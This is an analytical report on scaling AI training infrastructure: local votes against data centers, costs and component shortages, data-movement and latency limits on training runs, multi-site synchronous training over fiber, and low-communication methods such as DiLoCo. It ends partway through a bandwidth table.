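On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organization Capital B. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in places that held no vote. The Gallup poll is better evidence of national opinion, but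 people who oppose data centers in a poll may do nothing to stop a project.

Data Center Watch, a research group, counted 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. They averaged about $5 billion each, which implies a typical size of around 100 megawatts if that figure includes the chips, or around 400 megawatts if it covers only the buildings. Either way, communities are fighting projects smaller than gigawatt campuses too.

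The biggest sites have mostly gone ahead. In mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's map showed 76 sites operating, 20 under construction and 8 contested, blocked or canceled. These counts overstate the industry's success, because the first two groups come from Epoch AI's database, while AIAIAI.FYI compiled the short list of contested, blocked or canceled sites by hand.

The American measures are local, so for now they redirect construction more than they limit its total. When one town refuses, a developer can try the next, and at least 37 states offered data centers tax incentives in late 2025, though the IEA notes that growing opposition could put those incentives at risk. A national government can block construction across the whole country. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and has since invited applications for just 200 megawatts, according to the IEA.

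### The cost of a gigawatt

The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center, including its computers, costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt. That is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. Epoch AI's figures for a hypothetical ten-gigawatt network come to about $24 billion per gigawatt, but they cover only the buildings ($90 billion) and the server racks ($150 billion).

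At the IEA's price, a campus the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would cost around $100 billion, and a ten-gigawatt campus would cost $400–500 billion. The leading cloud companies together planned to invest $715 billion in 2026. A company could therefore afford a ten-gigawatt campus only over several years, and only if it could raise money on this scale.

Companies now have to raise much of the money for data centers from outside. The big cloud companies used to pay out of their profits, but the spending planned for 2026 would use up almost all the cash their operations generate. In 2025, AI companies issued around $200 billion in debt.

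OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio shows how much support lenders may want. Its developer, SB Energy, is majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. NVIDIA has guaranteed the residual value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, so it would cover some of the loss if the assets turned out to be worth less than expected. The guarantee is worth roughly $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts but nothing in operation yet, and its stock market filing lists dependence on OpenAI as a risk.

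In the autumn of 2026, investors became less willing to take such risks. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Technology shares had their worst day in a year on November 5. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Falling share prices do not stop a campus that is already funded, so any effect on the largest sites would probably appear in projects planned for 2029 and later.

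### Shortages of parts

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory per GPU in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as making ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

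Advanced packaging, which encloses the finished chip and connects it to power, was already scarce in 2025. Helium became a concern in 2026 because chip factories use it for cooling and have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants.

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 9% of one year's supply. One campus of that size is therefore possible even during the shortage if its owner can outbid other buyers, but a dozen in the same year would need more than the whole year's supply.

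The IEA still expects data centers to grow despite these shortages. Earlier in 2026 it projected that the world's data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The November outlook puts the figure at about 1,000 terawatt-hours, as Kitson reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

### When moving data takes longer than computing

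Even a company with all the power, money and chips it wanted could reach a point where adding chips to a training run no longer helped much. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 where that point lies. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* sets out their argument.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Before a chip can multiply two matrices, it has to read them from memory, and afterwards it has to write the result back. For two square matrices with *d* rows and *d* columns:

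arithmetic ≈ 2*d*³ operations

memory traffic ≈ 3*d*² numbers read or written

If the matrix width *d* is large, the arithmetic takes far longer than the memory traffic, and the chip stays busy. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter. If the matrices are small enough, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Larger training runs force engineers to split the work into smaller pieces. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and 100 times the compute. But the arithmetic in each layer for each batch grows only about tenfold, and much of the remaining growth comes from taking more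 steps. If the run still has to finish in three months, each step must be shorter, so more chips must share each layer and each batch.

Traffic between chips also increases as a cluster grows. Engineers slow the increase, but don't stop it, by combining data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. The number of chips is the product of the three degrees of parallelism, while the traffic from each method grows only with its own degree.

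In their model, a three-month training run can grow efficiently to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with around 15 trillion parameters. A company could exceed this limit by adding chips, but each chip would be idle more of the time, so each additional FLOP would cost more.

### The latency wall

Latency sets a harder limit. Training steps run one after another, and the layers within each step are also computed in sequence. Even with unlimited chips, a step takes at least as long as the signals take to pass between chips.

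Let *N* be the number of parameters, *B* the number of tokens in a batch, *T* the length of the run, *L* the number of layers and *t* the delay for one exchange between chips. A run on 20*N* tokens takes 20*N*/*B* steps, so the time available for each is:

time available per step = *T* × *B* / (20*N*)

With the four exchanges per layer that tensor parallelism needs, the minimum is:

minimum time per step = 4 × *L* × *t*

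The run can finish on time only if the second figure is no larger than the first, which gives an upper limit on the size of the model:

*N* ≤ *T* × *B* / (80 × *L* × *t*)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in the run. The largest possible model would have about 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because the time is spent waiting for signals. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

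Larger batches or longer training runs can move this wall. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute rises with the square of *N*, so a batch ten times as large raises the limit a hundredfold, and a run twice as long raises it fourfold. Batch size offers much more room than run length, because developers rarely train for more than six months, as better chips and methods arrive in the meantime.

### What has changed since 2024

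Both limits depend on how fast the critical batch size grows. In their main estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the cube root of the model's size. Measurements that Zhang and colleagues had published a few days earlier imply faster growth. If the estimate uses those measurements instead, chips stay busy up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 100 times the original threshold.

Later evidence points the same way. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the size used in the latency calculation. In 2025 Epoch AI planned a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 2,000 trillion tokens, using newer measurements by Bergsma and colleagues that implied a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. A 100-day run would then have 4.8 seconds per step, about a thousand times the 4.3-millisecond minimum. If the extrapolation is right, latency between neighboring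 chips is hardly a concern at that scale. But that batch is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest, and the plan assumes that engineers have solved the problem of moving data inside each site, so the soft limit may still apply.

Training on more tokens per parameter makes the limits tighter. Developers now often use far more than 20, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses 500 tokens for each parameter active at a time. The latency wall limits the number of tokens a run can process, so if nothing else changed, this ratio would lower the wall by a factor of 25, to a little under 10³⁰ FLOP. In practice, more data also allows larger batches, which would offset much of this reduction.

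Newer hardware helps only if all its parts improve together. In the 2024 model, the H100 reached its efficient limit sooner than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic had sped up more than its memory and network. NVIDIA's later NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with eight in the servers Meta used for Llama 3, which should ease the bandwidth problem. Latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of hardware since 2017. (Chips that fail during a run are a nuisance for engineers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not count them as a fundamental limit.)

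The limits apply mainly to the part of a training run in which each step depends on the one before. A growing share of compute goes to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Separate groups of chips can do much of that work independently.

### How close the largest runs are

As of October 2025, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The original soft limit is 40 times higher, and the latency wall is 40,000 times higher. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run would reach the soft limit in early 2028 and the latency wall in the early 2030s.

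The largest sites are closer to the soft limit than the known training runs are. Suppose Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one run for three months, at 40% utilization:

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,900,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is a little under half the threshold. Fairwater Wisconsin, with three times the computing capacity, would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the same assumptions. So the campuses due in 2028 are the first where a training run could test Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original estimate, if the owner used the whole campus for it. If the faster growth in batch size holds for large models, even that run would be about 100 times too small for chips to start sitting idle.

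### Limits on a place and limits on a run

The grid connection, the capacity of nearby lines, the gas pipeline and the vote of the local council all limit what a company can build in one place. The company can also build elsewhere, and linking several sites would let it use their combined power for one training run. Ten gigawatts split among 20 sites is 500 megawatts each, which a single transmission corridor can easily carry. But each site would still be subject to the long wait for connections above 200 megawatts. Avoiding that wait would take at least 50 sites, each with its own permits and neighbors. Splitting a run therefore makes electricity easier to find but requires many more communities to agree.

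Money and parts limit a training run of a given size whether it uses one site or many. Data centers with ten gigawatts of facility power would cost $400–500 billion on one campus or spread across fifty, and would use nearly a third of the AI servers that memory makers can supply with memory in a year. Transformers and turbines are scarce everywhere, although a company that uses spare capacity at existing power plants needs fewer new turbines.

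The data-movement limits also apply when a run is split across sites, as long as every chip has to finish one step before the next begins. Splitting the run leaves the number of steps unchanged, and long links make each step take longer. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so it covers less than two kilometers during the 9-microsecond delay in the latency calculation. The exchanges inside each layer therefore have to stay within a site, but gradients can travel much farther because the chips combine them only once per step.

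## Can ordinary synchronous training run across distant sites?

Multi-site training, in which one operator spreads a training run over several sites, does not need a new algorithm. In data parallelism, groups of chips already combine their gradients only once per step. Apart from rounding, the combined gradient is the same whether the groups share a building or sit in different states, so the model should be just as good. Distance can only slow training, by an amount that depends on how long each step takes, the size of the gradient, and the amount of fiber between the sites.

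### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked through a deliberately extreme case in which data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, are connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Together the sites would have ten gigawatts of facility power, enough for about 51,000 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, or 3.7 million GPUs.

The chips train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. For comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters and trained on over 30 trillion tokens. At 30% utilization, the run takes about 100 days. Epoch AI assumes the whole run is pretraining (learning to predict text), the hardest part of training to split up.

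Each site computes a gradient from a share of the batch that matches its computing capacity, and then the sites combine their gradients. With the batch of 1.1 billion tokens that Epoch AI assumes, the time available for each step is:

2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days / 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI allows the exchange between sites to add no more than 5% to the time each training step takes, or about 250 milliseconds for a 5-second step. The whole run would then last at most five days longer than on a single campus.

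Part of the 250 milliseconds goes to the travel time of light, which needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber:

4,800 km × 5 microseconds ≈ 24 milliseconds

Epoch AI's version of ring all-reduce sends data in both directions at once and needs one trip around the ring instead of the usual two. Switches add 28 microseconds at each site, less than a millisecond in total.

The rest of the time goes to pushing the gradient through the cable. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). With links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) between neighboring sites:

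1.15 petabits / 6 Pbps ≈ 190 milliseconds

The exchange therefore takes around 215 milliseconds, just within the limit, but the links would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic that carries 0.2 Pbps. In one second, an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradient of a model with only about 560 million parameters.

The servers could keep up with such links. Even the smallest site, with about 300 megawatts, would have about 1,530 racks, whose network ports could send a combined 44 Pbps. Two links of 6 Pbps would leave plenty of that capacity for traffic within the site.

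### What the fiber would cost

One pair of fibers can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second. A 6 Pbps link therefore needs nearly 120 pairs. Epoch AI prices the network as follows.

| Item | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Underground installation | $53,300 per km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches, about 240 per site | $21,600 each | $120 million |
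| Whole network | | about $410 million |

The network comes to about 0.5% of the $90 billion cost of the buildings, without counting the server racks.

Extra fiber is cheap once a company has dug the trench. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200, because most of the cost is labor, equipment and permits.

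But Epoch AI's total leaves out amplifiers, which operators place every 60 to 100 kilometers on a long link because light fades as it travels. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $500–1,000 per kilometer. With one amplifier station every 80 kilometers, that is $40,000–80,000 per station, which looks low for equipment that has to boost nearly 120 fiber pairs.

A larger omission is the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a link. At 800 gigabits per second each, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. Every $1,000 in the price of a module would add $345 million. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, the whole network would cost almost $4 billion, which is ten times Epoch AI's figure but under 2% of the cost of the buildings and racks. The network might exceed 1% of construction costs, but its cost is unlikely to determine whether a company spreads out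 a run of this size.

### Which assumption matters most

The time that the exchange adds to a step, as a share of the step, is:

added time = (light delay + gradient size / bandwidth) / step time

If a run's length and number of tokens are fixed, step time is proportional to batch size. The table changes one assumption at a time, and its last column gives the bandwidth that would bring the added time back to 5%.

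| Case | Step time | Exchange at 6 Pbps | Added time | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's case | 4.8 s | 216 ms | 4.5% | 5.4 Pbps |
| Ring twice as long | 4.8 s | 240 ms | 5.1% | 6.1 Pbps |
| Twice the total parameters | 4.8 s | 408 ms | 8.6% | 10.8 Pbps |
| Half the batch | 2.4 s | 216 ms | 9.1% | 12.2 Pbps |
| Batch of 360 million tokens | 1.6 s | 216 ms | 14% | 21 Pbps |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 216 ms | 79% | No bandwidth is enough |

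Distance matters least. Doubling the length of the ring adds only half a percentage point, because light's travel time takes up 24 milliseconds of a step that lasts almost 5 seconds. A larger model is a bigger problem, but the company can solve it by laying more fiber.

Batch size matters most, partly because it's so uncertain. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from small experiments to a run with far more data. The working rule based on Zhang and colleagues' measurements, 22.9 × *D*^0.47, gives about 360 million tokens for the same run, which would triple the added time compared with Epoch AI's estimate. The last row uses the largest batch that DeepSeek-V3 trained with. Below about 110 million tokens, the light delay alone takes up more than 5% of a step, and adding fiber wouldn't reduce that delay. The company would have to shorten the ring or accept a slower run.

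This also explains why Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024. They calculated that a signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and thought this delay would be a problem for ordinary synchronous training, as it would be if each step took a fraction of a second. They also expected links of only about 1 Pbps between regions, which would make each step 25% longer in Epoch AI's case.

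All the figures for added time are pessimistic because they assume that the chips stop computing while the sites exchange gradients. The backward pass starts with the model's last layer, so a site can begin sending that layer's gradient while it is still calculating the others. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the exchange a real system can overlap with computation in this way.

### A test over 1,000 kilometers

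In the clearest public experiment, NVIDIA trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 first on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* reports that the split version ran at over 96% of the original speed, with utilization falling from 51% to 49%.

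The software combined gradients in three stages. First, the GPUs in each data center added up their gradients, leaving each GPU with one piece of that site's total. The two data centers then exchanged these pieces and added them together. Finally, the GPUs within each data center shared the finished pieces with each other. The long link therefore carried each site's total once, instead of a separate gradient from every group of chips. The software also split the transfers into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out this overlap.

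A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Light in a straight fiber would need about 10, so the cable's route and the equipment along it roughly doubled the delay. The same increase on Epoch AI's ring would be like doubling its length, and would raise the added time from 4.5% to 5.1%.

The experiment supports the basic idea at a modest scale, but Epoch AI's plan has over a thousand times as many GPUs, more than ten times as many sites, and a gradient about 200 times as large. NVIDIA did not publish the link's bandwidth or the batch size, so the 4% loss can't be extrapolated to other runs. NVIDIA also reported only speed, not the number of tokens or the quality of a finished model.

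### Frontier runs on more than one cluster

Google has trained leading models across several data centers at least twice. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on "superpods" of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in more than one data center. According to *Gemini* (2023), the chips within each superpod split up the model, and Google used only data parallelism between superpods. Training was synchronous, and Google's existing network was fast enough for it.

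*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google used the same approach for that model, with several pods of 8,960 chips each. Google did not publish the distance between the data centers or the bandwidth. Based on the computing the model probably needed, Epoch AI estimates that training used 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 megawatts, and suspects that the pods were in two to four buildings close together. They could have been farther apart, since Patel and colleagues identified three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln. Light would take less than half a millisecond to reach even the fourth. No public evidence shows which of Google's sites trained Gemini 2.5.

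Goodput is the share of a cluster's time that goes to useful training steps. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller-scale training of Gemini 1.0. The drop is poor evidence about the effect of distance. The Gemini Team attributes the lost time to recovering from failures, and on a run of this size hardware interrupted training several times an hour. Goodput also measures a system against its own normal speed, so it would not change if long links slowed every step by 10%.

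Google's method of handling failures would also be useful across distant sites. When some chips fail, the software drops their group and continues with the rest. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and the run continues at about 97% of its usual speed until the group recovers. In principle, a run on 23 equally sized sites could lose its connection to one of them and keep about 96% of its chips.

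OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, explained that the computing it needed "was not available as part of one cluster," as quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*. It is unclear from his remark how many clusters OpenAI used, how far apart they were, or how they divided the work. Two clusters can be on the same campus and still have separate networks.

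### What companies have disclosed in 2026

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent account of a current frontier model, describes training on a single campus. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. The campus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several linked buildings, though Meta hasn't said how many it used for Muse Wonder. Goodput was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning. Meta counted one interruption for about every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be one every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Even without long links, this run lost far more time to failures than the 5% that Epoch AI allows for distance.

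Meta connects groups of data centers with a layer of large switches that can carry 16 to 48 Pbps between a pair of regions, according to its *Building Prometheus* (2026). That is roughly three to eight times the capacity of each 6 Pbps link in Epoch AI's ring, so companies already design for links of that size. Still, the chips in a building can send data out about 4.5 times as fast as the links to these switches can carry it. Meta does not give the distances between these regions, but it plans to scale AI across regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

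Microsoft has gone furthest in public toward joining distant sites. Its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Each campus is meant to run as one coherent cluster, and a dedicated fiber network connects the two. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The company chose distant locations because of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said developers now need to be able to "train across multiple regions."

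Scott Guthrie, the head of that business, said at a company conference in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. If one link had that capacity, sending Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter gradient would take 2.9 seconds and make each step about 60% longer. A model with around 5 trillion parameters would stay within the 5% limit if its steps were equally long.

Microsoft has not named any model that trained across both Fairwater campuses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes using the network to move different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to wherever chips are free. Two sites can divide those jobs between them without exchanging gradients at every step, so a working link is weak evidence of synchronous training across it.

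Google has announced the largest multi-site cluster. According to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), the company's new network can connect 134,000 of its latest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. Inside the data center, the network has a capacity of up to 47 Pbps. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) explains that traffic between sites uses an older network called Jupiter, but does not give Jupiter's capacity over distance. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* sets a goodput target of over 97%. These are design figures, and Google has not tied them to a completed run.

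| Case | Distance between sites | Bandwidth between sites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Not published | Not published | Completed model |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not published, probably short | Not published | Completed model |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | Not published | Completed model |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | Not published | Speed test |
| Muse Wonder | One campus | None needed | Completed model |
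| Microsoft Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Up to 0.4 Pbps | Network built, no run named |
| Google's million-chip cluster | Not published | Not published | Announced capability |

No public record confirms that a frontier model was trained across distant sites. Google and OpenAI trained leading models on several clusters but did not publish the clusters' locations. NVIDIA published the distance between sites, but for a much smaller test. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private, so a long-distance frontier run could already have happened without outsiders knowing.

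### Why a company might still prefer one campus

Epoch AI concludes that its ten-gigawatt run is technically feasible, but expects companies to choose a single campus whenever they can get enough power for one. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, and engineers have to schedule work, save copies of the model and synchronize chips across many places. In synchronous training, a problem at one site holds up all the others. Patel and colleagues note that a single chip running 10% slow slows the entire run by 10%. The same would happen if one site took 10% longer than the rest, unless engineers reduced its share of the batch.

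Late messages cause similar trouble inside a single cluster. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026), which describes the network in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters, reports that the slowest messages largely determine the speed of very large synchronous runs. That network spreads data over many paths and automatically routes around failures. A ring of distant sites has far fewer alternative paths. Epoch AI's average of 215 milliseconds per exchange would therefore be a poor guide to training speed if one exchange in a hundred took several seconds.

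Permits are another reason to build one campus. A company that builds 23 sites has to deal with 23 sets of local rules, workers and suppliers. It also needs permission to run fiber across state lines and along highways. Getting that permission takes time even though the fiber is inexpensive, and the company can't use the combined cluster until the ring is finished.

The last argument for one large campus is that it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that don't. Tensor parallelism and mixture-of-experts models already produce traffic that has to stay within a site. If researchers found a better method that needed constant communication throughout the cluster, the owner of 23 smaller campuses could not adopt it. The current trend favors spreading out, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data need less communication. But training methods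 change every few years and a campus lasts for decades, so the trend could reverse while the campus is still in use.

Microsoft is preparing for both frequent and occasional data exchanges. It built Fairwater Atlanta with two stories to shorten the cables between racks, and then connected it to a campus 1,100 kilometers away.

Most of Epoch AI's reasons for spreading training across sites come from the limits on how much power one site can get. Spreading out also makes later growth easier, because a network can add sites after a single campus would have run out of land or power. Epoch AI also considered whether users near a site would get faster answers, but dismissed this benefit because it would save at most about 25 milliseconds, while users typically wait seconds for a model to start answering.

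Epoch AI forecast that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and would prefer networks of sites once they needed more than ten gigawatts. Some companies already had plans for single campuses well beyond a gigawatt. The data center developer Crusoe had said that its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming could grow to ten, and OpenAI has since leased its Ohio campus. Microsoft instead connected two campuses while both were still well below a gigawatt. If it uses the link for synchronous pretraining, multi-site training will have arrived at a much smaller scale than Epoch AI expected. A company with less fiber than Microsoft would have to let each site take many training steps between exchanges, which requires a different algorithm.

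## How do low-communication algorithms train one model on separate clusters?

Low-communication training divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own full copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the algorithm has to merge them without losing what each one has learned. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023) developed it from federated learning, a technique for training a model on many people's phones without collecting their data.

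### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo uses two kinds of step. An inner step is an ordinary training step inside one learner, and an outer step merges the learners.

At the start of a round, all *M* learners hold the same parameters, θ. Each learner then takes *H* inner steps on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales each parameter's steps according to that parameter's recent gradients. Learner *i* finishes with its own parameters, θᵢ, and subtracts them from the ones it started with:

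Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

This difference is the learner's outer gradient. It isn't a true gradient, because it records where *H* steps of training took the model and not the slope of the error at one point. But it has one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so the learners can average it in the same way:

Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum of all Δᵢ

The outer step then updates the shared parameters using Nesterov momentum, an older optimization method that keeps a running total, *v*, of past movements:

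new *v* = μ × *v* + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × new *v*)

The momentum μ sets how slowly old movements fade from the total, and the outer learning rate η sets the size of the step. Douillard and colleagues found that μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7 worked reliably. Every learner starts the next round from the new θ but keeps its own AdamW records. Sharing those records too tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

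### Why plain averaging does worse

If μ is 0 and η is 1, the outer step gives θ − Δ, which is the average of the learners' parameters. The original form of federated learning merges models this way. Douillard and colleagues tested an outer step without momentum and got clearly worse models, even after tuning its learning rate.

Part of the reason is that averaging cancels much of the learners' movement. Each learner trains on different text, and Google researchers later found that the outer gradients are almost perpendicular to each other. If eight learners each move a distance of 1 in perpendicular directions, their average movement is only 1/√8, or about 0.35. Much of what cancels is noise from the particular text each learner saw. The useful part is small in any one round, but it tends to recur, and momentum builds up whatever recurs. If Δ were the same in every round, *v* would level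 off at 10Δ, and each outer step would move the model by:

0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × 10Δ) = 7Δ

Movements that change direction from round to round get far less of this boost.

Momentum may not be the only remedy. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) replaced plain averaging with Iso-C, a rule that other researchers had designed for combining finished models. Iso-C evens out the strengths of the directions in the combined update so that a few strong ones don't dominate. Without any momentum, it beat standard DiLoCo with momentum. This suggests that the underlying problem is interference between the learners' updates, which momentum only partly corrects. The evidence comes from models with at most a billion parameters.

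### How much traffic it saves

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each training step takes 5 seconds. Ordinary synchronous training at 16 bits per value needs:

10¹² values × 16 bits / 5 seconds = 3.2 terabits per second

With 4-bit updates every 100 steps, the average falls to:

10¹² values × 4 bits / 500 seconds = 8 gigabits per second (Gbps)

Exchanging data less often cuts traffic 100-fold, and using shorter numbers cuts it another fourfold. The remaining traffic would fit on an ordinary 10 Gbps business connection. Both figures count only one copy of the update, sent in one direction. In a ring all-reduce among eight learners, each would send 1.75 times as much.

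The 8 Gbps figure is also only an average. In the original DiLoCo, the learners finish their 100 steps, stop, and exchange the whole update at once. Over an 8 Gbps link, the exchange would take 500 seconds, as long as the 100 steps take, so the chips would be idle half the time. Limiting the pause to 25 seconds, or 5% of the training time, would require a 160 Gbps link, which would be unused for the rest of each round.

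### The first tests

Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight learners that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. All the runs in the table started from the same partly trained model.

| Method | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
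| Ordinary run with 8 times the batch | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight learners | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary run with 8 times the steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than the ordinary run that used the same time and computation, although it communicated 500 times less often. However, the single run in the last row, which processed the same amount of data in eight times as many steps, produced a better model than DiLoCo did. DiLoCo therefore gained speed by using data and computation less efficiently, as large-batch training also does.

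Adding learners brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96 and used eight times the computation. Rare or missing exchanges worsened results only slightly. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%, and randomly discarding half of all updates raised it by 2.1%. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of leading models at the time.

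### Sending the update in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes the algorithm in three ways to get rid of the bursts of traffic and the idle time.

Each learner now divides the model into fragments of a few layers and sends them in turn. With *H* = 100 and two fragments, for example, the learners send the first at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. They still exchange each fragment only once every 100 steps. If the trillion-parameter model had 100 equal fragments, the learners could send one at every step. That would be 40 gigabits every 5 seconds, or a steady 8 Gbps.

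The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the merged version comes back, each learner has changed its own copy, so it blends the two:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × merged version

With α = 0, the learner discards what it learned in that fragment during the wait, and with α = 0.5 it takes a simple average. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, waits of up to ten steps raised the loss (the prediction error) by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend waiting no more than five steps, which allows 25 seconds for an exchange if each step takes 5 seconds. A round trip between Chicago and Virginia took 21 milliseconds in NVIDIA's test, so the delay from distance hardly matters to this method.

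The last change shortens each value in the outer gradient to four bits, one for its sign and three for a power of two. The learners convert the values back to full precision before adding them, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating in the sum.

A simulation shows how much each change contributes by calculating the bandwidth needed for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. It assumes a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps.

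| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronous training | 391 Gbps |
| DiLoCo | 49 Gbps |
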